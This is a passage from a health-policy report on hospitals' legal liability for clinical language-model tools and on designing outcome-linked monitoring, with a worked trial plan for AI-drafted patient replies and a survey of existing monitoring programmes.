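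American hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and in many states they also have their own duty to provide reasonably safe equipment and systems. A claim against the scribe's vendor could be harder because American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and the vendor could point to instructions that told doctors to check every draft.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to spread this responsibility more widely. In a November 2026 brief, it argued that doctors, developers and health care organisations each have distinct duties, and that doctors should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In a statement on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA also supported limits on doctors' liability for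 AI errors and said worries about liability make doctors hesitate to use the tools.

The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in this outcome. Its argument is still strong, because studies in Kenya and Nigeria found that clinicians often failed to tell good advice from bad. Hospitals and vendors also control the logs, the updates and the budget for monitoring. If they carried more of the liability, they would have more reason to look for errors.

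Under a 2024 European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records. The patient still has to show harm and, in most cases, that the defect caused it.

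### Whether looking for harm creates a legal risk

Suppose a hospital reviews 500 notes written by an AI scribe and finds that 15 list drugs the patient had stopped taking. American courts usually ask what a hospital knew or should have known, so the hospital would have trouble defending a decision to do nothing, although the finding alone does not make it liable. A reasonable response might be to warn doctors, demand a fix or switch off the scribe. If the hospital ignored the review and another patient was harmed, her lawyer could try to use the review as evidence that the hospital knew of the danger.

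A hospital could conclude that it is safer not to look for harms. Owens and colleagues call this "strategic ignorance" and note that institutions are not always liable for harms they say they never knew about. A patient may also struggle to prove her case if nobody kept the model's draft or checked the tool.

This strategy is becoming riskier because guidance from bodies such as the Joint Commission now recommends monitoring, so a patient's lawyer can more easily argue that a careful hospital would have found the problem. Estiri warns that hospitals without monitoring will be unable to show due diligence when they face legal action. Price sees requirements to share safety information as almost entirely beneficial, since developers and hospitals already have a legal duty to make their tools safe.

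Another difficulty is that early outcome data are often uncertain. In the Kenyan trial, the crude failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted estimate favoured it. A lawyer could quote the crude rate and leave out the adjusted estimate. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how it will analyse the data, what result will trigger action and who must respond.

Group results are also weak evidence about one patient. In the earlier example of a tool that raised admissions from 2.0% to 2.2%, the tool caused 200 of 2,200 admissions, or about 9%. A patient who sues must usually show a probability above 50% that the tool caused her injury, so she would need other evidence, such as a wrong dose in a saved draft. Hospitals therefore face less legal risk from outcome statistics than they may think, and lawsuits give them little incentive to look for harms that are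 common but hard to trace.

### Legal protection for internal safety reviews

American law protects some internal reviews so that staff can discuss mistakes openly. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can prepare a safety analysis for an independent patient safety organisation. The analysis is then generally confidential, and a patient who sues usually cannot obtain it.

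The Act does not protect a patient's medical record or information that the hospital collects separately for another purpose. A committee's analysis of why a scribe recorded the wrong drugs might therefore be confidential, while the note and the ordinary software log would not be. The hospital can share protected findings only in certain ways, so other hospitals may not learn about the fault. Confidentiality may also make it harder for the hospital to show a court how carefully it monitored the tool.

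Most states have their own protections for committees that review the quality of care, but these vary. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the federal Act did not override this right. Hospitals in Florida can therefore be less certain that their reviews will stay private.

A federal rule of evidence also prevents patients from using a later repair to prove that a hospital was negligent. If UW Health had faced a federal lawsuit over its scribe, the patient could not have used the redesigned template to prove negligence. Many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair.

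Angus and colleagues suggest that as the benefits of AI become better established, a doctor or hospital could be liable for failing to use it. On present evidence, a patient would struggle to argue that her clinic should have used a language model. A trial clearly showing that the model reduced deaths would strengthen her case, even against hospitals that could not afford the tool or the staff to monitor it.

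## What an outcome-linked monitoring system would need

No hospital has the patients, staff or money to run an outcome study of every language model it uses. A workable system would check every model's output, track clinicians' decisions where a model can change them, and track patients' health for the few models that could do the most harm or good.

### Three layers of checks

| Layer | Which tools | What the hospital looks at | How often |
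|---|---|---|---|
| Output checks | All of them | Failures, unsupported claims, a sample of texts that clinicians read | Continuously, with a monthly review |
| Process measures | Those that can change a decision about care | Tests ordered, doses changed, urgent cases seen on time | Monthly or quarterly |
| Outcome study | Those with the most potential for harm or benefit | Admissions, deaths or symptoms, compared with similar patients whose clinicians lack the tool | Once for each major version, ideally shared between hospitals |

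In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues recommend that automated graders screen a model's outputs often and cheaply, and that people review the flagged cases. Small organisations could manage with a "lite" version, which combines basic safety guardrails with simple sampling and manual review. Even in a large hospital, people should review a random sample of outputs as well as the flagged cases, because otherwise nobody would see the errors that the graders miss.

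### Choosing the layers for a tool

Every tool starts with output checks. Four questions can help a hospital decide what to add.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does anyone use the text to make decisions about care? | Add process measures |
| Could a plausible error put a patient in hospital, or good advice keep one out? | Consider an outcome study |
| Does the tool reach so many patients that even a small effect would matter? | Consider an outcome study shared with other hospitals |
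| Has a trial already tested a similar tool with similar patients and staff? | Use its result, and check that local use resembles the trial |

A tool that suggests billing codes would usually need only output checks. An AI scribe also needs process measures, because other clinicians act on its notes. One hospital could rarely justify an outcome study of a scribe, but a group of hospitals could, because scribes now record so many visits. A chatbot that advises patients on their drug doses needs output checks, process measures and an outcome study before it goes into wide use.

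The answers can change after an update. Angus and colleagues note that some scribes now suggest diagnoses and treatments as well as writing notes. A hospital that turned on such a feature would need to reassess the scribe as decision support.

Paragon Health Institute proposes monitoring unpredictable devices, which it defines as those that give different answers to the same input. This definition leaves out errors that a tool makes every time. For example, an AI scribe that always copied an outdated medication list would count as predictable, even though it would be dangerous.

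Kellogg and colleagues would keep individual oversight for the riskiest tools, such as those that recommend treatment to patients without a clinician involved. That is sensible, but the Kenyan and Nigerian studies suggest that a tool can still be high-risk when a clinician is involved.

### The objection that outcome studies are impractical

Developers and hospital managers can fairly object that an outcome study of every tool is neither possible nor needed. Angus and colleagues call it "quite impractical" to rely on randomised trials by default, at least as researchers now run them. Studying many tools would also produce false positives, since about two in every 40 outcome studies of tools with no effect would show a statistically significant harm or benefit by chance.

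The objection does not justify skipping outcome studies. Angus and colleagues found that the monitoring standards proposed so far cover safety and process, but none includes a way to find out whether patients do better. The standards rest on a tacit assumption that earlier tests have shown a benefit, or that nobody needs to show one. For most language models in hospitals, no such tests exist.

Sharing results would keep the number of studies manageable. One good trial of drafted replies could guide hundreds of hospitals, much as one drug trial does. Each hospital would use its output checks and process measures to see whether its staff use the tool as the staff in the trial did. If clinicians in the trial edited most drafts but local clinicians send most unchanged, the trial's result may not apply.

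### A plan for drafted replies to patients

A hypothetical American hospital group wants to introduce a model that drafts replies to patients' messages. Over six months, each of its 450 primary care clinicians receives medical questions from about 100 different patients. The group's managers mainly want to save time, but a wrong reply could keep a seriously ill patient at home.

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint from November 2026, argues that a tool should have a monitoring plan before it goes live. It lists items to include in the plan, such as baseline performance, alert thresholds, the people responsible, and criteria for withdrawing the tool.

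| Part of the plan | What the group decides before 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Log | For each medical message: patient and message numbers, model and prompt versions, the records the model read, the full draft, whether staff saw it, and the reply they sent |
| Main outcome | Unplanned hospital admission or death |
| Time window | 30 days from the patient's first medical message during the study |
| Comparison group | Patients of 225 clinicians, chosen at random, whose drafts stay hidden for the length of the study |
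| Number of patients | 45,000 expected; at least 39,000 needed |
| Review dates | Output checks every week; outcomes on 12 July and 13 December 2027; then every year and after each major change to the model |
| Person responsible | The medical director for primary care, with a named deputy |

The main outcome excludes emergency department visits because a good reply may send a patient with chest pain there. Counting such visits as failures would penalise the tool for correct advice. Analysts should still report these visits separately, since a large rise could mean that the drafts are too cautious.

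A 30-day window is long enough to catch most harm from a missed warning sign or a wrong dose, but it would miss a cancer that went undiagnosed for a year because of a reassuring reply. A longer window would catch more of these cases, but it would also include more admissions unrelated to the message.

Each patient enters the study with her first message, before she has received a reply, because fast, friendly replies may encourage people to write again. If analysts counted every message, the clinicians with drafts might appear to have healthier patients only because more people were writing about minor problems.

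The comparison includes all patients of the clinicians assigned to each group, whether or not anyone used the draft. Clinicians who share a nurse who answers their messages should be assigned to the same group. The monitoring team should also check for admissions to other hospitals through insurers or a health information exchange.

### How many patients the plan needs

The group's past records might show that 2.0% of patients who send a medical message are admitted or die within 30 days. The group wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.6%. By the formula given earlier, it needs about 9,800 patients in each arm if their outcomes are unrelated. If each clinician has 100 patients and the correlation between those patients' outcomes is 0.01, it needs about 19,500 per arm, or 39,000 in total. The expected 45,000 patients leave some room for those the analysts cannot follow.

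A group with only 80 clinicians could not make up the difference by running the study longer, because 40 clinicians in each arm could provide the equivalent of at most 4,000 unrelated patients, less than half the number needed.

Even the larger study could miss a harm that matters, though it could rule out a disastrous one. In the study of drafted replies described earlier, clinicians used about a fifth of the drafts. If clinicians used the same share here, and drafts affected patients only when used, a rise of 0.6 percentage points across all patients would mean a rise of 3 points among those whose replies began as drafts. Monitoring this tool therefore has to rely heavily on the output checks and process measures.

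### Results that would pause or withdraw the tool

Keyes and colleagues tie Stanford's monitoring measures to specific actions, and the group's plan can do the same.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A reply that began as a draft contributes to a serious injury | Hide drafts on that subject the same day and investigate |
| Clinicians find three or more dangerous errors in 300 randomly chosen drafts | Hide all drafts about symptoms and medicines until the supplier fixes the fault |
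| Staff call or see ten percentage points fewer patients with urgent symptoms on the same day than in the comparison group | Hide drafts for messages that mention those symptoms |
| In July, admissions and deaths are so much higher with drafts that chance would rarely explain it | Pause the tool everywhere |
| In December, the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero | Withdraw the tool |

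Reading 300 drafts would take about 15 hours at three minutes each. If the reviewers find no dangerous errors, the group can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts contain one. The rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean 50 dangerous drafts in every 10,000.

The July review needs a strict threshold because early results vary widely. The group could pause the tool only if chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. With half the patients followed, the rate would have to be about 2.8% with the drafts, compared with 2.0% without them, to meet that threshold.

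In December, the interval should extend about 0.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the two groups have the same rate, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.4. The hospital group can then keep the tool, because it has ruled out the rise of 0.6 points that it set out to detect. If the estimate is 0.3, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, and the result is unclear. The hospital group could then limit drafts to administrative messages and look for another hospital group to join the study, because another six months with the same clinicians would add only about a third more information.

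### Who can switch the tool off

The medical director should not be someone who chose the tool or whose budget depends on it. Duke-Margolis recommends that health systems define who is responsible for the risks of a clinical AI tool for as long as they use it, so the plan also needs to cover what happens when the director leaves.

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk in which Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has authority to intervene before introducing an AI tool. The article distinguishes between overriding the tool once, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to restart. In the example, any nurse could discard a draft, a clinic manager could hide drafts in her own clinic, and the medical director could suspend them everywhere. A safety committee would have to approve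 a restart, so the director would not face pressure to make that decision alone.

Schabacker also questioned how much a brief human check protects patients if nobody audits it. The group could test its nurses in a training session, using invented messages and draft replies with planted errors. If the nurses missed a third of the dangerous errors, the group would know that having a nurse review every reply is a weak safeguard.

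Pausing a model is practical only if staff can still do the work themselves. Kellogg and colleagues warn that losing skills makes it harder to take a model offline, and suggest that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. A nurse could, for instance, answer messages without AI drafts one day a month.

### Systems that monitor the model

Several organisations have built or proposed parts of such a system for wider use. Most of these parts monitor the model's output or accuracy and would need other data to show how the model affects patients.

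Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS). Peter Embí, who leads the project, coined the term "algorithmovigilance" by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis et al., 2025) describes how the team developed VAMOS through nine design sessions and eight interviews with users. In that study, the team examined what staff need from such a system but did not test whether it improves care.

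Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes a dashboard that shows a tool's accuracy, drift and fairness, and how staff respond to its alerts. Users can set safety limits and pause an algorithm. Embí called the dashboard "clearly at a 1.0 version" and demonstrated it with a model that predicts readmissions. Those predictions can be checked against actual readmissions, while a drafted reply has no such obvious outcome. Even accurate predictions would not show that the model reduced readmissions.

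Embí says that hospitals must look at "the outcomes of interest" as well as technical measures. His team has made the software open source and formed a collaborative whose listed members include UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham. The members plan a network to compare a model's performance across sites, so that one hospital could learn from faults found by another. Embí has a financial interest because he holds a patent on VAMOS that the company VigilAI has licensed.

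Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, a method designed for language models. A hospital would group its tools by what the model does, such as summarising or translating, and look for faults across each group. For example, reviewers might read 100 texts a month from each of three summarising tools and normally find that 2% leave out something important. One month, they find five such texts from each tool. Chance would produce five or more for a single tool about one month in 20, so a hospital checking each tool separately might ignore them, but chance would produce 15 or more across all three tools less than once in 500 months.

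The hospital could then look for a shared cause. In Kellogg and colleagues' example, the omissions occur when a patient's record exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input solves the problem for all three tools. This is an efficient way to find faults that are rare in any one tool.

The measures Kellogg and colleagues propose include factual errors, edits, acceptance rates and costs, but not patient outcomes. Adding outcomes to this design would be hard because the consequences of an error depend on the task. A missing drug may do far more harm in a discharge summary than in an insurance appeal. Kellogg and colleagues also leave error thresholds to future work, along with a "monitoring commons" that would let hospitals compare results.

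*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a simulated test of a monitoring platform at two NHS sites in Britain. The platform kept data at each site and tracked how often clinicians agreed with radiology software. The test did not include language models or patient outcomes, but a similar design could let hospitals compare drafted replies without sharing patients' messages.

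The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, has a programme to detect and correct declining accuracy in AI tools. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* page describes software that would extract the correct answer from patients' records, compare it with the model's answer and suggest or make repairs. The programme leaves out drafted replies, because the notice on SAM Daily (2024) limits it to "predictive AI components" and OrangeSlices AI reports that the tools must make a diagnosis or prediction that a later test or clinical action can confirm.

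### Registries and incident reports

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which wrote guidance with the Joint Commission, planned in 2025 to add hospitals' own results to a national registry of AI models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Eleven health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine, were to choose common measures so that hospitals could compare results. The registry would help buyers if those measures were comparable, but a hospital could report a model's accuracy without knowing how the patients fared.

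CHAI proposed a national network of laboratories to test health AI but later dropped the plan. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, an anonymous executive who worked closely with the coalition says it "has thus far failed to deliver". Slides that CHAI presented in January 2026 show work groups on scribes, note summaries and chatbots, and a scheme to certify companies' monitoring software. In July, CHAI launched a project to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026), but those agencies do not run hospital wards.

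CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, now says the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Some states are setting up "sandboxes" in which companies can test health care AI while federal regulation stalls. A state could make these sandboxes far more useful by requiring each company to name a patient outcome and a comparison group before testing starts.

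ECRI collects reports of problems with medical devices and opened its network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Like the FDA's database, the network can reveal unusual faults but not how often harm occurs. ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. As of November it was still recruiting hospitals, and Schabacker gave no timetable. The work is about devices, so it may leave out most scribes and chat tools.

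Paragon has proposed an "aggregated outcome data registry". Software in each hospital would search individual records for errors, safety events and bad outcomes linked to an AI device, then send anonymous totals to the shared registry. A record-system company could run the registry, and the FDA would set its goals. Paragon's next steps include finding hospitals, manufacturers and money.

Reporting only totals would protect privacy but make fair comparisons difficult. If one hospital reported more deaths than another, analysts would need to know how ill each hospital's patients were, so hospitals would have to break down their totals by age and illness.

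### Networks that hold patient outcomes

Epic's Cosmos, a pool of hospital records, could help researchers learn what happened to large numbers of patients, including some who later went to another contributing hospital. To evaluate drafted replies, researchers would also need the text of each draft, which model wrote it and whether the clinician used it. It is unclear whether Cosmos holds any of this. Epic also sells some of the tools such a study would compare, so researchers outside Epic would need access to the data.

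Angus and colleagues propose a national network representing the full range of American hospitals. It would start with past records for testing models. Hospitals would then regularly report which tools they use and how, as in the FDA's Sentinel programme, which uses health data from many organisations to look for safety problems with drugs and other medical products. Eventually the network would run randomised comparisons, with data staying at each hospital.

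Sentinel shows that such a network is possible, although Angus and colleagues say it took considerable effort to make the data consistent and shareable. Language models would be harder to track than drugs, because a pharmacy's bill records which drug a patient received and when, while a reply drafted by a model produces no bill. Every hospital would first have to log its use of models in the same way.

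The network would also need federal money. Angus and colleagues cite an earlier federal programme that spent $35 billion promoting electronic records. More than 97% of health systems adopted the records within a decade. A shared log would require much less new equipment than electronic records did, but hospitals would have to agree on what it should contain and persuade competing suppliers to provide that information.

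### Randomised tests during ordinary care

A hospital that can randomise within its own record system does not have to wait for a national network. Embí's team at Vanderbilt is running randomised trials of AI, including one of decision support to prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Angus and colleagues want hospitals to routinely introduce tools in random order, and call for standards and training to support this. Randomisation can link a language model's outputs to patient outcomes as long as the hospital keeps the drafts.

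The most promising funded programme is ADVOCATE, for which ARPA-H has set aside $62.7 million over four years. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, are building AI agents that would support people with heart failure between visits and provide some care without waiting for a clinician. In Updoc's design, a language model converses with the patient, but each action must satisfy a separate set of rules written by clinicians. The teams have 24 months from the award to apply for FDA authorisation.

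Stanford University is building a supervisory system to monitor these agents. It filters out unusual outputs, checks the rest against rules and sends difficult cases to an auditing agent, which explains its verdict on each claim. Kaiser Permanente plans to run the agents silently at first and then in randomised trials. It will do this in a system with 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. Duke University will test them across five health systems and at rural sites. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently assess clinical outcomes as well as technical performance.

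ADVOCATE plans to collect both the model's outputs and patient outcomes. Heart failure is a good condition to study because it often puts people in hospital. If 20% of patients were admitted during the study, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 6,000 in each group to detect a fall to 18%. But the results will not arrive for some time, and they will have little bearing on AI scribes or drafted replies.

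| System | Status in late 2026 | Language-model outputs | Patient outcomes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAMOS | Built; network across sites planned | Not in the published example | Yes, to check predictions | A way to score free text; a comparison group |
| Capability-based monitoring | Proposed | Yes | No | Thresholds, shared logs, outcomes |
| FAMOS | Tested in simulation | No | No | Language models and real use in care |
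| PRECISE-AI | Government programme, closed to new proposals | No | Test results that confirm a diagnosis or prediction | A way to handle drafted text |
| CHAI registry | Announced in 2025 | Perhaps as summary scores | Not in the announced plan | Outcome measures and comparison groups |
| ECRI's reporting network | Running | Only in reported incidents | Only reported harms | The number of uses; a comparison group |
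| ECRI's work for the FDA | Starting | Only for devices, if at all | Not yet specified | Hospitals, measures, a timetable |
| Paragon's registry | Proposed | Errors in devices, as totals | Bad outcomes, as totals | Tools that are not devices; a comparison group |
| Cosmos | Running | Unclear | Yes | Drafts, model versions, evidence of use |
| National network (Angus and colleagues) | Proposed | Data on how hospitals use each tool | Yes | Money, shared logs, suppliers' cooperation |
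| Randomised tests in the record system | In use at a few hospitals | Yes, if the hospital keeps them | Yes | Staff, training and routine use |
| ADVOCATE | Funded; agents in development | Yes | Yes | Results; other illnesses and tools |

Hospitals could combine their results without any of these networks if they agreed on one plan in advance. Five groups with 80 clinicians each could use the same tool, outcome, time window and method of random assignment. Each would analyse its own records and share only its estimate and confidence interval. Together they would have 400 clinicians, enough for the comparison of drafted replies that none of them could complete alone. Their ethics boards would probably treat such a project as research.
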